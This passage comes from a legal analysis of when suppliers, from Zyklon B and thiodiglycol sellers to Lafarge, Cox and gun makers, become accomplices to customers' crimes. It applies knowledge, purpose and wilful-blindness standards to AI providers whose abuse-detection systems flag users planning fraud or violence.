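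The other reason is that Alcolac was further removed from the crime, since it dealt with a shell company while Van Anraat dealt with the Iraqi government. The victims alleged that Alcolac had "actual or constructive knowledge" of where the chemical would go. Constructive knowledge means that it should have known, which is not enough even under a knowledge standard. The allegations were strong evidence that Alcolac suspected a weapons programme somewhere but weaker evidence that it knew whose, and its goods went to both sides of the war.

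Chemical suppliers can also escape liability because they sold before there were public warnings of chemical weapons use. Melchemie, a Dutch company, sold Iraq 1,850 tonnes of thionyl chloride, which dye and pesticide makers also use, on orders placed in 1982, 1983 and 1984. Iranian victims of mustard gas sued it in The Hague. In Prakken d'Oliveira's *Appeal hearing in case against Melchemie et al. regarding mustard gas attacks* (2026), the victims' lawyers report that the court dismissed the claims in 2023. It could not establish that the company knew, or should have understood, that Iraq was making mustard gas with the product. The victims lost even though they had asked for a less demanding test than van Anraat's prosecutors had to meet. They appealed, and a hearing followed in June 2026. Van Anraat began deliveries in 1985, after a United Nations investigation had reported mustard gas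 in the war and many governments had restricted the chemicals used to make it.

### Guns for Charles Taylor

Guus Kouwenhoven was a Dutch timber merchant with large logging interests in Liberia during Charles Taylor's presidency. Prosecutors accused him of bringing arms and ammunition into the country, in breach of a UN embargo, for Taylor's forces to use against rebels and civilians. Rifles and ammunition have a lawful use in war, but the embargo made these deliveries illegal however the weapons were used.

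The case shows how difficult it can be to prove that a supplier helped at all. In 2006, the trial court convicted Kouwenhoven of breaking the embargo but acquitted him of complicity in war crimes. In the *Kouwenhoven case* (2008), the Court of Appeal in The Hague acquitted him of everything because it found the witnesses unreliable. The Supreme Court overturned that judgment in 2010 and ordered a new hearing. In 2017, the appeal court in 's-Hertogenbosch convicted him of arms trafficking and complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 19 years.

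That court relied on conditional intent. Kouwenhoven had close dealings with Taylor and knew what kind of war his forces fought. The judges found that he had supplied them with arms, company trucks and men, and had knowingly accepted a considerable chance that they would use this help to commit war crimes. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2018. By then Kouwenhoven was living in South Africa, where a magistrate refused in 2020 to extradite him.

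### A cement plant among armed groups

A subsidiary of Lafarge, a French cement company, paid armed groups, including Islamic State, to keep its plant at Jalabiya in northern Syria open, according to Eurojust's *National Jurisprudence summary*. In 2018, investigating judges charged the parent company with complicity in crimes against humanity. A Paris court threw out that charge, reasoning that the company had paid to keep the plant open and not to join in the atrocities.

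The Cour de cassation, France's highest criminal court, overturned that decision in September 2021. Its judgment, available in English as *Appeal No 19-87.367* (2021), applies the Criminal Code's general rule that an accomplice is someone who knowingly helps. An accomplice must know that the others are committing or about to commit crimes against humanity and that his help makes this easier, but he need not belong to the criminal organisation or support its plan. Mines and Communities quotes the judges as saying that the "knowing payment of several million dollars" to an exclusively criminal organisation was enough, even if the payer was pursuing a business. The judges explained that requiring more would leave many accomplices unpunished, even though crimes of this kind depend on large numbers of them.

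This ruling decided whether the charge could go ahead. The court confirmed the charge in 2024, but the investigation was still open in April 2026, so no court has yet convicted Lafarge of complicity.

In the separate trial for financing terrorism, a Paris court convicted Lafarge, several former executives and some intermediaries on 13 April 2026, according to JusticeInfo's *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026). The judges found that the company had paid nearly €5.6 million to Islamic State and two other groups in 2013 and 2014. They rejected its claim that it was extorted, because it could have closed the plant, and said that "no one could have been unaware" of Islamic State's atrocities. The court gave Lafarge the maximum fine of €1.125 million and ordered it to pay €4.57 million jointly with four executives for breaking sanctions. Bruno Lafont, its former chief executive,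 was sentenced to six years in prison and taken straight to jail from the courtroom. Lafarge and eight co-defendants appealed later that month, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France* (2026).

The offence is separate from complicity because it applies even if the group never commits an attack. The French law firm Gide, in *Jugement Lafarge* (2026), argues that the judges reduced the mental element to nothing by holding it enough to pay an organisation knowing that it was terrorist, without any ideological motive or wish to fund an attack. The criticism goes too far, because the statute itself covers people who merely know that the money is meant for terrorism. But Gide has a point about a gap in the reasoning. Islamic State governed towns as well as carrying out attacks, so someone who knowingly pays it does not necessarily know what a given payment will buy. The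 judges answered that the money had helped the groups to arm and train fighters.

American law generally tends to require purpose, but it also punishes this kind of payment on knowledge alone. Lafarge pleaded guilty in the United States in 2022 to conspiring to provide material support to terrorist organisations, and paid about $778 million. For that offence, the defendant need only know that the recipient is a designated terrorist organisation or engages in terrorism.

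### The same cases under the other standard

The last column of the table is a prediction about the same facts.

| Supplier | Goods and lawful use | What pointed to knowledge | Standard and result | Under the other standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesch | Zyklon B: killing lice | Travel report, two stenographers | Knowledge: convicted | Purpose: convicted if he offered to train the SS |
| Weinbacher | Zyklon B | His position in the firm | Knowledge: convicted | Purpose: acquitted |
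| IG Farben managers | Zyklon B | Tonnage, committee seats | Knowledge: acquitted | Purpose: acquitted |
| Van Anraat | Thiodiglycol: dyes and inks | Direct dealings with Iraq, known earlier gas attacks | Conditional intent, with findings that amount to knowledge: convicted of war crimes complicity | Purpose: uncertain |
| Alcolac | Thiodiglycol | Official warnings, shell buyer, huge orders (all alleged) | Purpose: suit dismissed | Knowledge: suit probably goes to trial |
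| Melchemie | Thionyl chloride: dyes and pesticides | Nothing sufficient before the end of its sales | "Knew or should have understood": suit dismissed, then appealed | Purpose: suit dismissed |
| Kouwenhoven | Arms: lawful fighting | Closeness to Taylor, known conduct of the war | Conditional intent: convicted | Knowledge: probably convicted. Purpose: probably acquitted |
| Lafarge, crimes against humanity | Money: anything | Negotiations, press reports | Knowledge: charge stands, no trial yet | Purpose: charge probably fails |
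| Lafarge, financing terrorism | Money | Internal documents, press reports, hidden payments | Knowledge: convicted, then appealed | Purpose: probably acquitted |

A purpose requirement would probably have protected Weinbacher, Kouwenhoven and Lafarge from liability as accomplices. Kouwenhoven had good reason to want Taylor to win, because his timber business depended on the regime, but wanting an army to win does not mean wanting it to kill civilians. Perišić was acquitted on the same reasoning. Lafarge wanted passes for its lorries, so it would have a good defence to complicity under the International Criminal Court's reading of purpose, although prosecutors could still argue that it knowingly contributed to a group's crimes.

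Van Anraat's case is the hardest to predict. The finding that he acted only for money would be his best evidence, but a profit motive does not rule out purpose. He was also in much the same position as Direct Sales, the morphine wholesaler. Iraq used up thiodiglycol by making gas, so his next order depended on Iraq making more. He kept supplying a programme that other suppliers had abandoned, in quantities that made sense only for weapons. An American jury could reasonably infer that he meant to help Iraq make mustard gas, but it would also have to infer that he meant to help Iraq use it.

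Under a knowledge standard, Alcolac would probably have faced a trial, but it might still have won. Its lawyers could have argued that selling to a suspicious buyer doesn't prove the company knew about attacks on the Kurds. After *Cisco*, the claim would now fail under either standard.

Nobody in the table was convicted on general awareness alone. Requiring knowledge rather than purpose exposed suppliers to liability if they had specific information about a customer, but it did not make IG Farben's managers or Melchemie liable.

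### What carried weight

Knowing who the buyer was seems to have been necessary for a conviction. Tesch supplied the SS, van Anraat the Iraqi government, Kouwenhoven Taylor's forces and Lafarge Islamic State. But it was not sufficient, because the IG Farben managers and Melchemie also knew, or could easily have found out, where the goods were going. A shell company between seller and user makes knowledge harder to prove, but it can also be evidence against a seller who knows it is a shell.

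The volume of a supplier's sales helped show knowledge only when somebody could estimate the lawful need. The American judges excused vast deliveries of Zyklon B because a crowded camp needs insecticide. An order ten times larger than any before it, from a stranger and for a chemical under export control, is harder to explain. In Van Anraat's case, volume helped the judges connect him to the attacks. He supplied at least 38 per cent of the thiodiglycol that Iraq obtained from 1980 to 1988, and all of it in the later years, so they had no trouble making that connection. Dutch law required only that his help made the crime easier.

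Concealment is the most ambiguous of these signs. The Paris judges treated Lafarge's use of intermediaries and disguised payments as evidence of intent. But a company that hides a payment may be hiding a breach of sanctions, and Alcolac's guilty plea likewise established an export offence but nothing about the attacks on the Kurds. Concealment shows that the supplier knew it was doing something wrong, but prosecutors need other evidence to show that it knew it was helping its customer commit the crime.

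In nearly every conviction, the most damaging fact was that the defendant kept supplying after learning what the supplies were used for. The defendant could then no longer plead ignorance, and had made a series of choices rather than one sale it might regret. Van Anraat sent twenty shipments. Lafarge negotiated with Islamic State when it could have shut the plant. Melchemie's first-instance victory fits this pattern, because its orders all came early in the war, when less was known about Iraq's gas.

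Courts can more easily infer that a supplier knew of a customer's crime when the product has few lawful uses, but every product in these cases had some. Tesch's lawyer argued that supplying something with a legitimate use could never be a war crime unless the supplier meant it to kill people. The court convicted Tesch anyway, and no later court in these cases treated a lawful use as a complete defence.

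### How far a model resembles these goods

A general-purpose model is most like Lafarge's money. Both are harmless in themselves and useful to almost everyone, so whether supplying them is incriminating depends mainly on who receives them and what the recipient does with them. The French rule would fit the user in case B, who uses his account only for fraud, and a French court could well treat a provider that knowingly kept serving him as an accomplice. It would fit less well if the account belonged to a mostly honest debt-collection firm with three fraudulent employees, because the French judges relied on the recipient's exclusively criminal purpose. The rule would not apply to the provider in case A, which has not identified any criminal user.

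The size of an order is a weaker sign of criminal use for a model than for thiodiglycol. A chemist can estimate how much of the solvent a textile mill needs, but there is no normal number of requests for a lawful customer of a model, and a fraudulent letter takes no more computing than a wedding invitation. The content of the requests is much more revealing. Alcolac never saw what became of its barrels, whereas a hosted model receives the user's instructions and writes the letter. Tesch's prosecutors relied on a bookkeeper's memory of a note he had burnt, while prosecutors in case B could read the requests to the jury.

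But a company can store a request without anyone there knowing what it contains. The prosecution's argument that Tesch must have known "every little thing about his business" was plausible for the owner of a specialist firm. It is much weaker for a company whose computers answer a hundred million people and whose staff read very few of the conversations. The manager in case B is exposed to liability because he read a report. Drosihn's acquittal suggests that an employee who writes such a report but has no power to close the account would not be liable.

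AI providers are also easier to replace than van Anraat was. Iraq depended on him once other suppliers had withdrawn, but a fraudster who loses one AI account can open another with a competitor. Tesch's lawyer argued in mitigation that the SS would have got what it wanted without Tesch, but the court sentenced him to death. The judges who upheld Taylor's conviction were more receptive to the argument that a supplier's replaceability matters, at least for isolated crimes.

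The main difference between these suppliers and AI providers is the seriousness of the crimes. Judges applied a standard of knowledge or conditional intent to the suppliers in cases about gas chambers, chemical attacks and massacres, and the French court expressly relied on the nature of crimes against humanity. Fraud against pensioners is serious, but a court could accept all of these convictions and still require more than knowledge in case B. The suppliers also had few enough customers to know the important ones. The gun makers that Mexico sued in *Smith & Wesson* are a closer match for the provider in case A, because their products pass through dealers to huge numbers of strangers.

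## What counts as knowledge when there are millions of customers

Tesch could probably have listed his largest customers from memory. A company with millions of customers may be almost certain that some use its product to commit crimes, and even be able to estimate how many, without being able to name one. This is general awareness. Specific knowledge means knowing that an identified customer is committing, or is about to commit, an identified kind of wrong. The provider in case A has only general awareness of its fraudsters, while the provider in case B has specific knowledge of one.

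American judges have decided whether a company is liable for being generally aware that some customers break the law, in suits against a maker of video recorders, three social media companies, several gun makers and an internet provider. The companies won all of these cases. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against two distributors of file-sharing software, but they had done much more than know that their customers were breaking the law.

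### Choosing not to find out

Wilful blindness is the main exception to the rule that a defendant must actually know. The leading American case is *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). A Hong Kong manufacturer called Pentalpha copied a deep fryer patented by the French company SEB, using a sample it bought in Hong Kong, where SEB's fryers carried no US patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but didn't tell him that it was a copy. He failed to find SEB's patent, and Pentalpha sold the fryers to American companies. A company is liable for inducing others to infringe a patent only if it knows that they are infringing.

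The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech Appliances* that a jury could treat Pentalpha as having known. A wilfully blind defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk, which the justices thought too close to recklessness. Pentalpha withheld information from its lawyer, which the decision's official summary calls "even more telling" than its choice of an unmarked fryer.

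This doctrine works best when there is a particular fact to avoid. If a provider's software has flagged an account for fraud, and a manager who expects to find fraud tells staff not to open the file, the provider probably meets both requirements. A provider that knows some of its users are fraudsters but never builds a system to find them probably does not, because failing to look is different from deliberately acting to avoid seeing. This is a little perverse, because a company can keep its knowledge general by spending less on its abuse team.

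Wilful blindness also substitutes only for knowledge, so under a purpose standard, proving it helps a prosecutor no more than proving that the defendant knew.

### Video recorders and file sharing

The modern cases on mass-market products began in copyright law. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film and television companies sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder because customers used it to copy their programmes. Sony knew in a general way that customers might do this. The Supreme Court held that recording a programme to watch later was lawful, so the machine was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses" and Sony was not liable for selling it to the public.

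In *Grokster* (2005), two companies distributed file-sharing software that had lawful uses, but they had advertised it to users of earlier services known for piracy. They had built no filters, and they earned more when people used the software more. The Court held that a jury could find them liable, because *Sony* bars judges from presuming intent from the nature of a product but doesn't require them to ignore direct evidence of intent. The Court added in a footnote that failing to prevent infringement would not have been enough by itself.

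### The nightclub attack

On 1 January 2017, a gunman acting for Islamic State killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. Relatives of one victim sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under an anti-terrorism statute that covers anyone who aids and abets "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". They alleged that Islamic State had recruited members and raised money on the companies' platforms for years, that the companies knew this and removed too little of its content, and that their algorithms recommended the group's videos to people likely to be interested.

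The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). Justice Clarence Thomas started from a 1983 case that Congress had named as the model for the statute. In that case, Linda Hamilton kept the books for the burglar she lived with, who melted down stolen gold and silver in their garage. He killed a man during a break-in. Hamilton wasn't there and may not have known of the killing, but the 1983 court held her liable for it because she had knowingly helped him turn stolen goods into money and violence was a foreseeable result of burglary.

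That case requires a helper to be generally aware of having a role in something illegal, and to knowingly and substantially assist the wrongful act. Thomas accepted that the relatives had adequately alleged general awareness. He held that the appeals court was mistaken to treat this as proof of knowing assistance too, because knowing assistance concerns the defendant's state of mind about the wrongful act itself.

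Thomas then explained that courts weigh the help and the state of mind together. If the help is slight or remote, the plaintiff needs stronger proof of a guilty mind, and if it is direct and extraordinary, a court may infer one more readily. The relatives' case was weak on both. The companies had treated Islamic State like their billions of other users, and nobody alleged that the gunman had used the platforms or that the group had planned the attack there. Thomas regarded the algorithms as part of the platforms' infrastructure because the algorithms matched any content with anyone likely to view it.

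The relatives' main complaint was that the companies had failed to act. Thomas compared them to bystanders, whom the law rarely holds liable unless they had a duty to intervene. He knew of no duty requiring a communications company to cut off customers it discovered were using its service for crime. Even if such a duty existed, he did not think it would turn such distant inaction into knowing and substantial help. The relatives' theory would also have made the companies liable for every Islamic State attack anywhere.

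He left open that a company might be liable if it provided routine services "in an unusual way", chose to promote a terrorist group's content, or sold the group something very dangerous, citing the morphine wholesaler in *Direct Sales* for the last. An AI provider would want a court to compare its model to a telephone, and a plaintiff would reply that a model, unlike a telephone, writes content for its user.

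Lower courts have to work out what mental state the opinion requires. In *Reading Minds* (2025), a student note in the *Columbia Law Review*, Mentzer finds three tests in the opinion: pure knowledge, true purpose and an intent to facilitate. Mentzer recommends relying on the sliding scale, which probably describes how judges decide such cases but gives little guidance to a company that wants to know in advance whether to close an account.

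### Gun makers and unnamed dealers

In 2021 Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers, including Smith & Wesson, Colt and Glock. Its government says that up to 90 per cent of the guns found at Mexican crime scenes come from the United States. A federal statute protects gun makers from suits over the criminal misuse of their guns unless the makers have knowingly broken a gun law. Mexico argued that they had, by aiding rogue dealers' illegal sales. It claimed that a small minority of dealers made most of the sales to traffickers, and that the makers knew who those dealers were and kept supplying them.

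The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the suit in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Mexico had not identified a single dealer, buyer or sale. A defendant can aid a whole category of crimes, but then the plaintiff must show help that is "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". The makers sold to wholesalers, who sold to dealers, and Mexico gave no reason to think that the makers monitored individual dealers. Mexico cited a newspaper article naming 12 dealers whose guns often turned up at crime scenes, but the article itself said that sales volume or location might explain this. Kagan concluded that the makers knew only that some unidentified dealers broke the law and could have done more to find them, which she called indifference.

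Kagan also doubted that Mexico would have won if the makers had known the dealers' names. She thought it "far from clear" that selling to known lawbreakers on the same terms as everyone else could ever be aiding and abetting. Direct Sales had gone further by offering special discounts and using high-pressure sales methods. Kagan didn't have to decide this point, but her remark is the Supreme Court's strongest hint so far about case B, and it favours the provider. It is consistent with *Rosemond*, where knowledge was enough to make an active participant liable, if a seller who treats all customers alike is not an active participant in their crimes.

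Mexico also complained about the marketing of guns such as a Colt pistol decorated with a portrait of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata. Kagan answered that such guns may appeal to millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans as well as to cartels. The provider in case C could not make that argument, because few people visit a forum for stolen card numbers for a lawful reason.

### The internet provider that kept its infringers

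The social media companies and the gun makers could say that they didn't know which customers were responsible. This was harder for Cox Communications, an internet provider with about 6 million subscribers. Sony Music and other copyright owners hired a firm that traced illegal copying of music to particular internet addresses, and the firm sent Cox 163,148 notices in about two years. Cox warned subscribers and suspended service, and it could close an account after 13 notices. In those two years it closed 32 accounts for infringement and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. Cox replied that its system had ended 98 per cent of the infringement identified to it.

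A jury awarded the copyright owners $1 billion. The Fourth Circuit, which had also decided *Backun*, ordered a new assessment of damages but upheld liability. It reasoned that a company that keeps serving customers it knows are infringers is culpable enough to be liable for their copying.

All nine justices voted to reverse in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on 25 March 2026. Thomas wrote for seven of them that a provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, and that a plaintiff can prove this in only two ways. One is to show that the provider induced infringement by actively encouraging it through specific acts, as Grokster did. The other is to show that the service was tailored to infringement, with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Neither applied to Cox, because it had discouraged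 infringement and internet access has many lawful uses. Knowing about infringers and doing too little to stop them was not enough to make it liable.

According to the copyright scholar Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, the majority seems to have rejected a test that appeals courts had used for over 50 years, under which knowledge plus a material contribution was enough for liability. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, warn critics against losing sight of the bigger picture but agree that the majority "mangles the ordinary meaning of 'intent'". If Cox's chief executive had kept an infringer's account open because he liked the man and wanted him to go on copying, he would have intended to help, in the ordinary sense of the word. Neither of Thomas's routes covers him, so the test in *Cox* is in this respect narrower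 than the purpose standard in the Model Penal Code.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but did not accept that there are only two routes to liability. She pointed out that a provider could now safely sell a connection to a customer who says he needs it because the other company in town cut him off for piracy. She also thought the ruling made a 1998 statute pointless, because the statute protects internet providers that have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers, and they no longer need that protection. Thomas answered that the statute creates defences and does not make anyone liable.

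Sotomayor would have applied the ordinary law of aiding and abetting. It requires intent, but she would let a court infer intent if the defendant knew that the consequences were "certain, or substantially certain". Her example is someone who hands over a gun knowing with certainty that the recipient will shoot somebody. He could be liable even if he did not want anyone shot. This is close to a knowledge standard, and it would put the provider in case B at serious risk of liability.

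Cox escaped liability under her test because a notice identifies a connection, not a person. She reasoned that if Cox received three notices about a family home, it would be substantially certain that more infringement would happen there, but would not know which member of the household was responsible or whether a neighbour was using the Wi-Fi. This argument is weak for a family, because not knowing which of four relatives is copying music is very different from not knowing which of 6 million subscribers is, and Cox could have closed the account either way. It is much stronger for the connections that Cox sells to universities, hospitals and smaller internet companies, which may have thousands of innocent users.

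### Near certainty about a crowd

Sotomayor's substantial-certainty rule seems to cover case A too, because the provider is substantially certain that some user will commit a fraud. It usually doesn't matter in law whether wrongdoers can name the people they harm. A man who puts one poisoned bottle on a supermarket shelf doesn't know who will drink it, and any particular shopper very probably won't, but he knows it will kill someone.

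The poisoner, however, knows which bottle he poisoned, and he is practically certain that this one act will kill. The provider in case A helps a hundred million people separately. It can correctly believe that its help to each of them is almost certainly harmless, and it is certain only that some of the help will lead to harm.

This kind of certainty depends on the company's size. Suppose that one customer in 30,000 is a fraudster and that customers arrive at random. A company with 1,000 customers has about a 3 per cent chance of serving at least one fraudster, while a company with 140,000 has about a 99 per cent chance. If being practically certain that some customer is a fraudster counted as knowledge, the company would become an accomplice just by growing, even though its customers were no more dangerous and it treated each of them the same way.

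Defenders of liability could say that the provider knows that keeping its whole service running will help a crime. But the hardware chain will also certainly help some burglar by staying open for another year. To distinguish the provider from the chain, defenders would need a reason other than the certainty that some crime will be helped.

One possible test is the proportion of customers who are criminals. If a man lends crowbars to ten strangers after learning that exactly one of them will burgle a house that night, he is no more certain than the hardware chain that a burglary will follow, but most people would blame him far more. Each borrower has a one in ten chance of being the burglar, and the man could easily refuse them all. People blame him for taking a large risk without good reason, which is how the law defines recklessness. Near certainty about a population is therefore good evidence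 of recklessness, or of carelessness in designing the product. It is not knowledge of any one crime, so a prosecutor who charges a provider with aiding a particular fraud must prove more than that.

General awareness can also gradually become specific knowledge. Suppose case A's hundred million users include 3,000 fraudsters, and the provider's software flags 90 per cent of them but also one honest user in every thousand. It will flag 2,700 fraudsters and about 100,000 honest people, so only about 3 per cent of flagged accounts will belong to fraudsters. If the software improves and wrongly flags only one honest user in 100,000, it will flag the same number of fraudsters but only about 1,000 honest people, and nearly three in four flagged accounts will belong to fraudsters. A prosecutor could then argue that the provider was aware of a high probability of fraud in each flagged account, which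 can count as knowledge under the Model Penal Code.

### Backpage and FedEx

Prosecutors of a mass-market company have to find evidence of purpose when there is no identified customer. The prosecutors of the classified-ads site Backpage found a lot. They relied on the Travel Act, a federal statute that punishes using the internet or other interstate facilities with intent to promote or facilitate certain crimes, including prostitution. Besides editing ads and coaching advertisers, Backpage's staff looked for prostitutes advertising on rival sites and offered them free trial ads, according to the indictment. The company also paid for links from a website where customers reviewed prostitutes. Prosecutors claimed that virtually all of Backpage's revenue came from illegal activity.

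The 2023 verdicts were nevertheless mixed. The jury convicted two executives of conspiring to facilitate prostitution, but convicted a co-founder only of one count of money laundering. It acquitted two managers who had supervised the moderators. A company's purpose doesn't automatically become the purpose of everyone who works there.

The FedEx indictment was mostly about knowledge. It alleged that officials had repeatedly warned the company about illegal online pharmacies, and that couriers had reported customers stopping their vans to demand packages of pills. FedEx had a special credit policy for online pharmacies because many of them shut down without paying their bills. This was special treatment, but it protected FedEx from unpaid bills and did not help the pharmacies sell drugs. FedEx said it had asked the government for the names of illegal pharmacies so that it could stop serving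 them. When prosecutors dropped the charges in 2016, Judge Charles Breyer said the company was factually innocent. The government had been more successful with UPS, which paid $40 million in 2013 to settle a similar investigation.

The most persuasive evidence of purpose is work that only a wrongdoer would need, such as rewriting an ad to hide that it sells sex. Seeking out criminals as customers is almost as persuasive, and Backpage, Grokster and Direct Sales all did it. Dependence on criminal income is weaker and needs support from other evidence, because a company can discover late that its customers are worse than it thought. Weak safeguards alone prove little, as the *Grokster* footnote confirms.

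Moderation can be evidence for either side. Cox's warnings and suspensions helped show that Cox did not encourage infringement, while Backpage's moderation helped the prosecution because it hid the crimes and let the customers stay. Prosecutors will therefore want to know what a company did with the accounts it caught.

### Which courts have to follow these rulings

*Sony*, *Grokster* and *Cox* are about copyright. Thomas relied on the fact that the Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, and said the Court was "loath" to go beyond its precedents. A judge in a fraud case is not bound by the two routes, though providers' lawyers will certainly cite them. Mann expects *Cox* to come up in disputes about "errant AI actors" (*Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement*, 2026).

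*Taamneh* interprets one anti-terrorism statute, but its survey of older tort and criminal cases makes it influential beyond that statute. Thomas acknowledged that criminal and civil aiding may differ, and Jackson wrote separately that the general principles he drew on "do not necessarily translate to other contexts". *Global-Tech* interprets a patent statute, but the justices borrowed its test from criminal law, so the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) suggested that the test might apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

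*Smith & Wesson* matters most for a federal prosecution of an AI provider. The case arose under the gun makers' immunity statute, but Kagan interpreted the general federal law on aiding and abetting, which prosecutors would also use to charge a provider with aiding wire fraud. Her requirement of pervasive and systemic help would protect the provider in case A. Her doubts about sales to known lawbreakers would help the provider in case B, although a trial judge could treat them as an aside.

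None of these decisions binds a state court applying its own state's law, whether in a fraud prosecution or in the lawsuits over ChatGPT users. Many states follow the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American tort law, which makes a person liable for giving substantial assistance to someone whose conduct he knows is wrongful. Under that wording, a victim in case B could argue that the manager's knowledge and the drafted letters are enough. A state judge might still find Thomas's reasoning about passive companies persuasive, and would then have to decide whether a company whose model writes the letters is passive.

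## Applying the standards to hosted models and API access

A company that hosts its own model usually starts out like the provider in case A, knowing only that some of its users commit crimes. It may end up like the provider in case B, where a manager has received a report about a particular user. In between, the user signs up, software flags a conversation, an employee reads it, the company closes the account, and the user may return under another name.

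Victims of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a mining town in British Columbia, and their families are suing OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco for negligence and for aiding and abetting the shooting. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and young half-brother at home, then five students and an education assistant at a school, and finally herself. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that OpenAI's systems had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier for what one complaint calls "gun violence activity and planning". According to the lawsuits, OpenAI closed the account but didn't tell the police, and she opened another.

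### From sign-up to the first flag

At sign-up, the provider learns the user's email address and perhaps a phone number and payment card, and the user ticks a box promising to obey the rules. The provider is not yet an accomplice under any of the tests unless it sought out criminals as customers, as the provider in case C did.

The provider's computers hold everything the user types from the first message. But a company knows things through the people who work for it, so the provider is still in case A until one of them reads the messages.

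Providers also run software to detect misuse. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and tools that match files against known ones. The company says that a single message may look harmless even when a pattern across several conversations does not. When the software detects possible misuse, it flags the account for a person to review.

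Suppose that a provider has a billion users, 1,000 of whom are planning violence. Software that catches 99 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everybody else would flag 990 planners, along with about a million people who are writing thrillers, researching history essays or venting about their boss. About one in a thousand flagged users would be planning violence.

The flag raises the probability that the user is a planner nearly a thousandfold, from one in a million to just under one in a thousand, so he is still almost certainly innocent.

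On these figures, a flag doesn't give a provider knowledge of a crime. A one-in-a-thousand chance that a flagged user is planning a shooting is far below the high probability that the Model Penal Code and the wilful blindness doctrine both require. It is also too low to count as the "considerable chance" that Dutch judges look for in conditional intent. A provider that leaves a flag unopened for a week doesn't believe that this user is planning a shooting. Continuing to serve a flagged user is arguably reckless because the possible harm is so great, but recklessness doesn't usually make anyone an accomplice.

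If the software were more accurate, a flag could amount to knowledge, as with the fraudsters in case A, but people planning violence are much rarer. For nine in ten flagged users to be planners, the software could wrongly flag only about 110 of the billion users, or one in nine million. More realistically, the software might rank its flags. If 400 of the 500 highest-ranked accounts usually belong to planners, a manager who knows this and tells staff not to open those accounts faces a serious risk of liability under a knowledge standard.

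Courts have already dealt with suspicious signs that fall short of knowledge in cases about banks. In *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005), a bankruptcy trustee alleged that banks had helped a company's executives steal from it despite many warning signs, including executives carrying cash out in duffel bags. California's Court of Appeal held that these allegations weren't enough, because the banks had to have actual knowledge of the specific wrong they were assisting. Most flags on AI users' activity are less suspicious than those cash withdrawals.

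The aiding claim depends on how the gunman's account looked among the other million on the day the software flagged it. This is easy to forget after a shooting, because the victims' lawyers know that the account was one of the 990, and the flag now looks like a warning that nobody could have missed.

### What human review changes

Suppose employees read all the flagged conversations, and they recognise nine in ten of the real planners but mistake one in a hundred of the other users for planners. They will confirm 891 planners and about 10,000 innocent people, so about one in twelve confirmed users is now a planner. If investigators then examine each confirmed case more closely and are just as accurate, about 800 planners and 100 innocent people will remain, so nearly nine in ten of the remaining users will be planning violence.

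The second figure slightly overstates the value of a second reading, because the second reader may well make the same mistake as the first. For example, both will mistake a novelist's convincing killer for a real one. Still, the calculation shows when a provider gains knowledge of a user's crime. A flag doesn't give the provider that knowledge and a single quick reading may not, but a careful investigation that ends in a written conclusion usually does.

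Reviewing this many conversations is possible. At five minutes each, about 45 people could review the million flags in a year. But they would be reading the private conversations of a million people who have done nothing wrong, and some users are suing over that. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled its users about how private their chats were. When OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it might pass threats to the police, people reacted angrily, as the journalist Al-Sibai reported.

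Whether a provider knew of a planned crime depends largely on what its reviewer concluded. At OpenAI, reviewers consider whether the activity breaks the company's policies and whether the user may carry out an act of violence. A user can break the policies without planning anything, so a ban doesn't prove that anyone at the company knew of a planned crime. The company notifies the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Imminence is a sensible condition for calling the police, but a knowledge standard doesn't require it. In English law, Bainbridge's jury had to find that he knew what type of crime the buyers intended, but not when they would commit it. A reviewer could conclude that a user is serious about shooting people but has set no date. The provider might then have good reasons not to call the police, and still be an accomplice under English law if it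 kept answering his questions about guns and he then shot someone.

If the provider keeps serving him, it is in case B, except that the planned crime is now a shooting. Under a knowledge standard, the provider is liable once the crime takes place. Under a purpose standard, it isn't liable unless it did more than leave the account open, although a California judge who followed *Lauria* might let knowledge suffice for a crime this grave. Under a specific direction standard, liability depends on what else the user does. If he also uses the account for his chemistry homework, the provider can say that it was helping a student in general, much as Perišić said that he was helping a war effort. That argument is rather weak, since the provider can refuse the questions about guns and still answer the ones about chemistry.

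The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs say OpenAI's investigators reached this kind of conclusion. According to their complaints, as Bond reports them, the company's Intelligence and Investigations team decided that Van Rootselaar's conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Canadian police. Thirty complaints filed on 2 September 2026 also allege that the public relations team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the recommendation. OpenAI denies this. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had taken part in the decision. He said the investigators report to him and public relations played no role. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier said the case didn't meet its internal threshold for notifying the authorities.

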